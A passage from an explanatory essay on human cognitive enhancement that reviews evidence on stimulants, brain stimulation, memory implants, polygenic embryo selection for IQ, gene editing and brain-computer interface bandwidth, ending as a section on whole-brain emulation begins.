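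A 2017 trial in chess players by Andreas Franke and colleagues also found that stimulants made people slower. The 39 players took longer over their moves and lost more games by running out of time, so the drugs had no significant overall benefit. Methylphenidate and modafinil improved results only after the researchers allowed for the lost time. The drugs may therefore help when players have time to spare, but not nearly enough to make them play like grandmasters.

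*Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that the drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. The drugs can also raise blood pressure and disturb sleep. Methylphenidate and amphetamine can be abused, and *The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that the law restricts both for this reason. Most trials gave a single dose, so they provide little evidence about the benefits or harms of years of use.

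### Electric currents through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp to make the neurons beneath more excitable. People can buy a device or build one at home. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh in which volunteers learned invented number symbols. Stimulating one area helped people learn the symbols but made their use of the symbols less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

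If that result holds, the current improved one skill while impairing another. But results across the field have been hard to replicate. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults, including only outcomes that more than one research group had reported, and found no reliable effect on any mental ability. Critics replied that they had combined studies with different electrode positions and tasks, which could hide a real effect. In 2017 Jared Medina and Samuel Cason examined the published p-values and found no sign of a real effect on cognition. Real effects produce many very small p-values, while selective reporting produces a cluster just under 0.05.

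There is also a physical reason for doubt. In 2018 Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues measured currents in human cadavers and found that about three quarters of the current went through the scalp and skull without reaching the brain. Stronger currents would reach it, but they are painful.

Alternating currents, which can be matched to the brain's own rhythms, have had more encouraging results. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day over four days, in experiments with 150 participants in total. Either short-term or long-term memory for word lists improved, depending on the brain region and rhythm, and the gain lasted at least a month. People who started with poorer mental performance gained the most.

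### A memory implant

Electrodes implanted in the brain bypass the skull. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and these patients can volunteer for memory tests while the electrodes are in place. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the best-known trial, of eight patients, in 2018. Their implant was meant to improve memory, unlike those that help paralysed people communicate.

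The researchers first recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus while each patient remembered pictures. They used the trials the patient got right to build a mathematical model that predicted the second part's spikes from the first part's. Then, as the patient looked at new pictures, they stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Memory improved by about 37% over the patient's own baseline in a short-term task, and by about 35% when the delay was longer.

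These gains are percentages of the starting score. A patient who remembers half the pictures would improve to 69% with a 37% gain, but somebody who already remembers 90% couldn't gain that much without exceeding 100%. Stimulation without a tailored pattern has made memory worse, as Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found in 2016 when they stimulated the hippocampus or a neighbouring region in 49 patients.

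Brent Roeder and colleagues, including Hampson, tested a simpler version on 14 patients in 2024, using fixed stimulation patterns meant to help them remember categories of pictures, such as animals or buildings. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed in about 38% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

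### Why a repair does not predict a gain

The larger benefit for people with poor memory fits a common pattern. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that stimulants likewise have stronger effects in sleep-deprived volunteers, and suggests that memory may improve partly because people are more alert. A drug that works this way would do little for someone who is already wide awake.

Too much of a chemical messenger can also be as bad as too little. Working memory, for example, seems to be best with a moderate level of dopamine in the front of the brain. In 2003 Venkata Mattay and colleagues gave amphetamine to people with different versions of *COMT*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks dopamine down. On the drug, people with the fast version, who presumably had less dopamine to begin with, used this part of the brain more efficiently, while those with the slow version did worse when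 the task was hard. The same dose can therefore move one person towards the best level of dopamine and another past it.

Some of the apparent difference in benefit between low and high scorers may not be real. People who score unusually low on one day tend to do better on the next without treatment, so a trial must compare them with equally low scorers on a placebo to show that the treatment helped. Easy tests also exaggerate the difference, because people with top scores cannot score any higher.

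Gains above the normal range may still be possible. Erythropoietin, a hormone used to treat anaemia, also improves endurance in healthy athletes, because extra red blood cells carry more oxygen even in someone who already has plenty. A brain treatment could work similarly if it supplied something whose shortage limits thinking in everyone. Researchers would have to show this in healthy people, preferably very able ones. The drugs and electrical currents tested so far have given healthy people small gains at best.

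The animal experiments show that genetic changes can enlarge a mammal's cortex, sometimes by altering only a few letters of DNA. These changes act on progenitor cells before birth, so they cannot enlarge an adult's brain. In adults, an average drug effect of 0.21 standard deviations would have to be about 14 times as large to take someone from average to the level of the most able person in 740. That level is still well within the human range, and no tested intervention has taken a healthy adult beyond that range.

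## Genetic predictions: embryo selection and gene editing

Proposals for genetic enhancement in people generally rely on the thousands of small DNA differences that already exist between people. Unlike the animal experiments, they rarely involve adding a whole new gene. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among embryos with different combinations of these variants, and laboratories might one day edit the variants directly. Both methods require knowing which variants are associated with higher intelligence.

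### How a polygenic score works

At millions of places in the genome, some people carry one DNA letter and other people carry another. To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much the average result changes with each copy of a variant. The score of a new person, or of an embryo, is the sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and w is its estimated effect, usually a small fraction of an IQ point. Researchers judge a score by its correlation, r, with the test results of people outside the original study. As with brain volume, r² is the share of the variation that the score accounts for.

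Polygenic scores are worse at distinguishing between siblings than between strangers, partly because siblings inherit their DNA from the same two parents. A score's variance among full siblings is about half its variance in the population, so its standard deviation is about 71% (1/√2) as large.

Scores also reflect advantages that don't come from a child's own DNA. Parents who carry variants associated with long schooling often have more money and more books, and richer ethnic groups carry somewhat different variants from poorer ones. Embryos from one couple share the same family wealth and ethnic background. According to Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine, a score that predicts years of education accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*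 explains that the remedy is to test how well the score predicts differences between pairs of siblings.

### The best of ten embryos

The expected benefit of choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread of the score among sibling embryos.

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers measure r by comparing siblings, so that family advantages drop out, the spread in IQ points is 15 × r / √2. For ten embryos the gain is therefore

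1.54 × 15 × r / √2 ≈ 16.3 × r.

The gain from embryo selection grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, that doubling the gain from selecting among ten embryos would require about 1,000 embryos. He considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic.

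A better score helps much more. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score, using the scores then available, would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo. They also studied families with many adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

### The 14-point claim

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF to score up to 20 embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). Nucleus presented the models behind the 14-point figure in September 2026. *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five.

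Both figures compare the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest. Parents who skip the test can expect an average embryo, and the expected gain over that is half as large, about 7.2 points. That would take an average child to about the 68th percentile.

The figure also reveals how accurate the score would have to be. The highest and lowest of ten draws are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the spread among siblings is

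14.3 / 3.08 ≈ 4.65 IQ points,

which gives r = 4.65 × √2 / 15 ≈ 0.44 and r² ≈ 19%. The figure for five embryos implies the same spread. Nucleus reports an accuracy of about 19% from its test on roughly 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, so its sums are right if that accuracy is.

Herasight, a rival company, has published a similar test. In 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, its score had a within-family r of 0.36 with a short reasoning test, which implies that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 5.8 points. After Herasight corrected for the noise in such a short test and included a smaller sample of American children, r came to 0.45, which implies a gain of 7.3 points. The correction makes sense in principle, since luck on the day of a test has nothing to do with which embryo is chosen, but it adds a quarter to the result and depends on how noisy the test is assumed to be. Nucleus's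 19% is close to Herasight's corrected accuracy and well above its uncorrected 13%. Herasight keeps part of its method secret, so nobody else can reproduce its score.

The Infinitesimal gives a lower ceiling. A 2022 study of siblings suggested that common variants could account for at most 14% of the variation in intelligence within families, which Gusev translates into a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. For comparison, the average person's score changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart. But the 14% comes from imperfect tests. If they were as noisy as UK Biobank's, correcting for the noise would raise the ceiling to about 23%, and Nucleus's accuracy would be possible but already close to the limit for common variants. Komando mentions an unnamed outside analysis that put the advantage at about 5 points, which implies an accuracy of only 9%.

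InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports that the computational biologist Lior Pachter objected to a different assumption behind the 10.8-point figure, that partners are genetically no more alike than strangers. This is false for cognitive traits. When similar people have children together, more of the variation lies between families and less between siblings. If partners' scores correlate at c, differences between siblings account for (1 − c)/2 of the variance instead of half. Pachter seems to be right, but his objection makes only a small difference. Even with c at 0.2, which is probably generous, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.2 points to 6.4.

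Ancestry matters more. Nucleus tested its model on people of European descent. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, although the East Asian American group was small. If the same holds for Nucleus, its 7.2 points would shrink to between 4 and 5 in these groups.

The average gain is also a poor guide to a particular child's IQ. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, then at Nucleus's accuracy the sibling with the higher score would have the higher IQ only 64% of the time. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices American advertising on the industry's behalf, recommended that Nucleus change or drop advertisements suggesting it could pick out the embryo with the highest future IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Nobody has yet measured the intelligence of children whose parents selected them this way, so every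 figure here is calculated from data on people conceived without selection.

### Selecting again and again

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked how much embryo selection could raise IQ with a perfect genetic score. They assumed that the additive effects of DNA account for half the variation in IQ, which makes the spread among sibling embryos 7.5 points. The last column below instead uses the 4.65-point spread implied by Nucleus's claim.

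| Selection | Gain in the 2014 table | Gain at Nucleus's claimed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Best of 10, five times over | under 65 points | under 36 points |
| Best of 10, ten times over | under 130 points | under 72 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis, considered only the common variants that ordinary genetic tests detect. These account for about a third of the variation in intelligence test scores, which lowers the maximum gain from selecting the best of ten embryos to 9 IQ points.

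A single round of selection therefore cannot take a family beyond the human range, however many embryos it has. The large predicted gains come from repeated selection. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, grow those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the process, and only the last batch would include an embryo meant to become a child. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might compress many generations of selection into a few years.

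The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have made both from mouse stem cells and raised healthy young from the eggs, but doing the same with human cells has proved harder.

Even with that step solved, the score would become less accurate with every round. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves and are only markers for a nearby variant that does. Making eggs and sperm, whether in a body or a laboratory, reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants. Repeated selection also favours variants whose effects the original study overestimated by chance. Cattle breeders deal with the same problem by measuring new animals and recalculating their scores. A laboratory could not do this during ten rounds of embryo selection, because it cannot measure an embryo's IQ. The limits of 36 and 72 points are therefore too high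 even if Nucleus's accuracy figure is right for the first round.

### Editing many sites at once

Embryo selection can only choose among the genetic combinations that the parents produce, while editing could in principle write any combination. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who has worked on genetic prediction, argued in 2014 that the potential gain is enormous, and a simplified version of his calculation shows why.

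Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, all equally, and that half of all the copies in the population are the favourable kind. Everyone has two copies of each, so an average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of a possible 20,000. People differ by chance, with a standard deviation of only about 71 copies. If this variation accounts for half the variance in IQ, each copy adds 0.15 points. A person with all 20,000 favourable copies would be

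10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500 points

above average, or 100 standard deviations. Hsu reached the same figure of roughly 100 standard deviations, though he doubted that an IQ score would mean anything so far out.

Nobody proposes starting with 10,000 edits. On the same assumptions, 100 correct edits would add 15 points, or somewhat more if the editors began with the variants that have the largest effects. Finding the correct edits is difficult because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so an association study usually identifies a group of neighbouring variants that are inherited together, without showing which of them causes the effect. This matters less for selection, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch, whereas an edit changes one letter. If only one edit in five hits the right variant, 100 edits would add 3 points instead of 15.

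We also don't know what else the edits would change, since most variants affect more than one trait. Herasight looked for harmful links in American children and found that those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and no more autistic traits than those with lower scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the company has a commercial interest in the result, the children were too young to show schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the finding covers only ordinary differences in score.

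Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, argued in a 2025 survey of methods that the hardest problem is what he calls epigenomic correctness. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and for about a hundred genes a child needs one copy with the mother's marks and one with the father's. Mistakes cause serious disorders such as Angelman syndrome. Making hundreds of edits would probably take many rounds of editing cells in a dish and discarding the failures, and cells kept that long tend to lose or scramble their marks. A laboratory could therefore produce a cell with the right DNA sequence but be unable to grow a healthy child from it. Repeated selection has the same problem.

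In 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced wolf pups with 20 gene edits, which gives an idea of the present scale of editing in animals. The company edited cells and then cloned them to produce the pups. Cloning fails so often that no responsible doctor would use it to make a child.

### Companies and law in 2026

Editing embryos directly avoids the long period in a dish but allows far fewer changes. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, which converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. Base editing has often worked better than earlier CRISPR methods, according to *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026). In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with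 a life-threatening genetic disorder, but they edited his liver cells, so he will not pass the change on.

The only people known to have been born from edited embryos are three girls in China. The scientist who edited the embryos, He Jiankui, was sentenced to prison for it in 2019. Britain forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would do so. At least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work towards editing embryos anyway, with the stated aim of preventing disease. A single faulty gene is a much easier target than intelligence, because doctors know which DNA letter to change and what the healthy version does.

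Embryo selection faces fewer legal barriers in America, where no federal law limits the traits that parents may choose. Opposition there comes mostly from professional bodies. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, and that traits such as intelligence and height fall outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has also warned that the practice is advancing faster than the evidence for it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided. British clinics may test embryos only for an approved list of serious conditions, which does not include low IQ.

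### Do the effects keep adding up?

Hsu's sum assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. This works well within the human range, where studies of twins and families find that most of the genetic variation in IQ behaves as if it were additive. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and the differences between living people may be too small to show whether the effects stay additive beyond that range.

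Farm animals are the best evidence that selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. If the standard deviation of weight in the 1957 flock was about a tenth of the mean, which is a guess, breeders had raised the average by more than 30 standard deviations in half a century.

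Selecting chickens for fast growth also made them prone to heart failure and lameness. Dairy cows became less fertile as their milk yield rose, until breeders began selecting for fertility as well. Breeders can correct such problems because they observe every generation and do not breed from the animals that do badly. A laboratory that made hundreds of edits in one step would not see the side effects until they appeared in the child.

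Weight and milk are also simpler targets than intelligence. The psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for maze performance, and after seven generations the "bright" and "dull" lines hardly overlapped. But when Lloyd Searle tested the two lines on other tasks in 1949, the bright rats were not generally better. The lines seem to have differed in traits such as interest in food and fear of the apparatus. Under strong selection, a polygenic score built on a two-minute reasoning test could similarly become a worse predictor of general ability, even though it predicts it well in people today.

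Adding up the effects of genetic variants must stop giving accurate predictions at some point, as height illustrates. If height depends on 10,000 equal variants and is 80% heritable, the reasoning that gives 1,500 extra IQ points also predicts a person nearly nine metres taller than average, whose skeleton and heart could not cope. The limits on a brain's wiring, energy and noise may constrain intelligence in the same way, but nobody can say at what score they would begin to matter.

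The available data end early. Among a million people, the highest polygenic score is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and at Nucleus's claimed accuracy that corresponds to a predicted advantage of

4.9 × 0.44 × 15 ≈ 32 IQ points.

No study of that size can check a larger prediction, because it contains nobody with a higher score. The few people with IQs around 160 are indirect evidence for a gain of 60 points, since their brains evidently work. However, much of their advantage may come from rare variants or luck that the score does not capture. Nobody has an IQ high enough to provide similar evidence for a gain of 200 points.

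## Brain-computer interfaces and the rate of human thought

A brain-computer interface could help an adult, whereas selecting or editing embryos can only change people who are not yet born. Any computing the interface added would happen outside the skull, free of the limits that size, energy and noise place on neurons.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has the most ambitious plan. His 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* describes the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest detect the strokes of a letter, and higher ones detect letters, words and ideas. He thinks a larger neocortex gave our ancestors language and art, and that adding more levels would bring another leap. Since the skull has no room for them, he would run the extra levels on remote computers. He expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to provide the connection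 in the 2030s, but nobody has built one that can do this. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* proposes that such robots could send out up to 6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build a faster link between people and computers. He thinks typing and speaking are too slow for people to keep up with artificial intelligence. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped found, has a similar aim. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, and it plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

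Kurzweil wants the computer to become part of a person's thinking, while Musk wants faster communication between a person and a separate computer. Nearly all the evidence so far is about this kind of communication.

### Reading movement and speech

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received the first Neuralink implant in 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how it lets him move a cursor by thinking. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Within weeks most of the threads had slipped out of place, and by Arbaugh's account only about 15% still worked. His control got worse, but after Neuralink rewrote the software it was better than before. He reached 8 bits per second on the company's cursor test, on which its engineers score about 10 with a mouse.

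According to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial of its implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible.

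Other implants decode speech. Electrodes record from the part of the cortex that controls the lips, tongue and throat while a patient tries to talk. Software estimates which speech sounds the patient is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely sentence. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute this way, but got 24% of the words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

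Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a much more reliable system in 2025. A man with ALS used its 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute, slightly faster than the average typing speed of 51 words a minute in a study of 168,000 volunteers cited by The New York Times (2024). He judged 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct, and in formal tests the system got more than 99% of words right.

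The same man also tried a system that turned his brain activity directly into a synthetic voice, with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues found that listeners understood nearly 60% of its words, compared with 4% of the words he spoke without it.

Devices that need no surgery are far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested a headband that controls a cursor. Users transmitted 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the headband and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* (2026) describes a system that identifies one of ten targets every four seconds, which gives at most log₂(10) / 4, or about 0.83 bits per second.

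### Writing into the brain

Sending signals into the nervous system has a longer history than reading them out. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a sense of touch through electrodes in his cortex while he controlled a robotic arm. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 21 seconds to 10.

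Sight has been harder to restore. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a 378-pixel chip placed under the retina of people who had lost their central vision. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could see meaningfully better with it, and most could read letters or words. Surgeons have also implanted electrodes meant to strengthen memory, with mixed results.

All of these devices restore something a person has lost, so their success does not show that they would help someone healthy. Card's patient benefited greatly from 56 words a minute because almost nobody could understand his speech. A healthy person who used the same implant instead of talking would communicate at about a third of the speed.

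Some evidence suggests that a brain can also use a new kind of signal. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues connected an infrared detector to the touch area of rats' brains, and within about a month the rats could find infrared lights. Linking human brains has achieved much less. In a 2019 experiment, two people watching a game similar to Tetris told a third whether to rotate a block. A computer read each decision through electrodes on the scalp and sent it to the third person's brain as magnetic pulses. The groups got 81% of the blocks right, but each message contained only one bit and took longer to send than a spoken "yes".

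### Ten bits per second

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compared many human activities and found that people perform them at about 10 bits per second.

Typing is their main example. A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An English word has about five characters. A keyboard offers dozens of keys, but the text so far makes the next letter easy to guess, so each character carries only about one bit of new information. The rate is therefore

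2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

To explain the result, Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters in one second, and that picking one of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions.

The same conversion works for speech and for the decoders, as long as it leaves errors aside.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
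|---|---|---|
| Very good typing | 120 | 10 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Handwriting decoder, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Speech decoder, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech decoder used at home, 2025 | 56 | 4.7 |

The figure of one bit per character comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whose estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The figure also helps explain why speech decoders work so well. The language model can predict most of a sentence from its context, so the electrodes only have to supply the rest.

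Slow fingers do not seem to cause the low rate, since memorising is slow too. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's full list ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, and some activities exceed it several times over.

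### A billion bits in

The senses could supply about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The million axons of the optic nerve each carry at most about 50 spikes a second, at roughly two bits per spike, or 100 million bits per second in total.

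This ratio exaggerates the contrast. The typing figure leaves out everything a reader could have predicted, but the figure for the eye counts each cone separately, even though neighbouring cones detect almost the same light. According to The New York Times, a high-definition video stream needs about 5 million bits per second after software has removed most of the predictable detail. With that as the input, the ratio is about 500,000 to one, which still needs an explanation.

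Zheng and Meister doubt that noisy neurons are the reason, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. They point instead to people thinking about one thing at a time. At a party, people can follow one conversation but not ten. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

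Nobody knows why the brain can follow only one line of thought at a time. A shortage of neurons is probably not the cause, because a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex has room for a vast number of such circuits. If so, neither a larger brain nor one with extra neocortex attached would necessarily overcome this limit.

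Zheng and Meister conclude that a Neuralink implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him as well.

### What more electrodes can add

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that better interfaces are useful but argues that what a person can express need not increase in proportion to a device's bandwidth. Engineers use "bandwidth" to mean the device's capacity, such as its number of electrodes. Jiang also considers which brain states software can tell apart and how fast users can form a message, recognise it as what they mean, and choose to send it. As capacity grows, people may at first express much more, because an implant can bypass damaged nerves and save the effort of moving. After that, Jiang expects more electrodes to bring smaller and smaller gains.

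Jiang offers no measured curve, but results from existing devices fit the argument. Arbaugh's control improved after he had lost most of his working electrodes. In 2001 Lendra Friesen and colleagues found that people with cochlear implants recognised speech no better with more than about eight active electrodes. Paradromics, an American implant maker, reported in 2025 that it had recovered more than 200 bits per second from the hearing area of sheep's brains as the sheep listened to tones. That is 20 times Zheng and Meister's figure for a person, but the signal reflected what the sheep heard, not anything they were trying to express.

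When Erin Kunz, Willett and colleagues decoded inner speech in 2025, the need for users to confirm their messages became a practical problem. They asked people with paralysis to imagine sentences without trying to say them, and the best result was 74% of words correct with a large vocabulary. The system could also pick up some words that people had not meant to share, so the team added a password that the user had to think before decoding began. A faster decoder would still need such a step, although prediction can reduce how often the user has to confirm a message.

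Jiang also argues that the brain evolved to control a body, so its timing suits muscles. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in small and large mammals, perhaps because muscle works at much the same speed in all of them. This makes a hidden stream of intentions running thousands of times faster than speech unlikely, but it is little evidence against smaller gains. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits per second and speak clearly at 13. If people could express thoughts as quickly as they read, they would communicate two or three times as fast.

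Skills would be harder to transfer than messages. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would not teach them to play, because the pattern fits the pianist's hands, muscles and past practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

### What the measure leaves out

Critics of the 10-bit figure say it ignores most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

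Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tries to put a number on what is missing. Angle heads Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in fast interfaces. He takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then requires

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This estimate treats every posture as equally likely and every joint as independent. Real movements are much more predictable, so the true figure must be lower.

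Angle's other objections are stronger. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, but the player has to recognise the animal, aim, and correct the movement by sight and touch. A robot that threw the ball on command would save that effort but spoil the game. Angle also points out that a low-rate message may need a high-resolution recording. A speed camera sends only a few characters to the billing office, but it needs a sharp photograph to read them. Jiang agrees, and both see this as a good reason to keep adding electrodes for patients.

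Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds little information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines in a range of orientations of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their visual cortex adapted, a change of log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But two bits are enough to describe the new range only to someone who already knows how a visual cortex works. They do not measure how much information a kitten's brain had to take in to adapt.

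The figure also does not measure how good a thought is. A chess player typically chooses among about 30 legal moves, or roughly five bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes produces about 0.008 bits per second, while a beginner who moves after ten seconds produces 60 times as many. If an enhancement made the beginner think as well as the grandmaster, the measured rate might fall. A low rate of expression is a problem for Musk's plan to speed up communication, but it does not limit how much better a mind could become.

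Some thinking may be faster than any speech. In 1990 Rodney Korba asked people to solve word problems silently and then spell out their reasoning in full. From the length of the full versions, he estimated that inner speech runs at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute, or about 330 bits per second. But people may add steps when they explain themselves, so the estimate is probably far too high. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought. He also said that nobody really knows why the limit exists, so it is too early to call it permanent.

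### Why put the computer inside?

Bostrom raised a different objection in his 2014 book, which was that healthy people would risk bleeding and infection for benefits they could mostly get from a desktop computer. The eye already delivers millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain interprets them. More data would not help unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. A device that did the interpreting itself would amount to an artificial intelligence, and it would work just as well outside the head.

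*Leverage Laws*, a 2026 framework for how people work with AI agents, estimates that a person can convey at most about 20 bits per second to a machine by speech. It finds more room for improvement in communication from machine to person, because a good diagram can convey far more per second than text read aloud, and viewing one requires a screen but no surgery.

Even an instant link might save little time. By Zheng and Meister's measure, a 30-word request contains about 150 bits and takes 11 seconds to say. If the computer then works for an hour, an implant that removed the 11 seconds would make the job 0.3% faster. The saving would matter more in work that needs constant exchanges between the person and the computer.

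Answering Bostrom would require evidence that a healthy person solves problems better with an implant than with a screen, keyboard and microphone, given the same computer and equal practice. No published trial has shown this.

An interface might pass such a test by using signals that people cannot report quickly. In 2006 Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed volunteers a rapid stream of 2,500 images while recording from their scalps. The recordings revealed when someone had recognised a target, without a separate button press for each image. Sorting the images by this signal moved 92% of the targets into the first 250. But software can now search images by itself, so this advantage has largely disappeared.

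Kurzweil's proposal has to be judged separately, because parts of one brain exchange far more than 10 bits per second. About 200 million axons join the brain's two halves. If each sends one spike a second at two bits per spike, they could carry up to 400 million bits per second. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 195,000 of those axons. Distance is less of a problem, because light in an optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, while a spike moving at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross the brain.

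The harder question is whether an adult brain could learn to use an added neocortex. A pair of Canadian twins born joined at the head have a bridge of tissue between their brains and reportedly share some of what they see and feel. Brains that grow up connected may therefore learn to use each other's signals. But adults who have been deaf from birth rarely learn to understand speech well through a first cochlear implant, even though the signals reach the brain. Someone given an extra neocortex in middle age might have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

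## Whole-brain emulation: requirements, costs and expected dates

Whole-brain emulation would replace the brain's slow, noisy neurons with a computer model, whereas a brain-computer interface leaves them in place. Researchers would map a brain in enough detail to build the model, then run it. They would not need a theory of how intelligence works, because if the model reproduces how each part responds to its neighbours, the behaviour of the whole should follow. In the same way, a program written for an old games console runs on a modern computer that imitates the console's chips.

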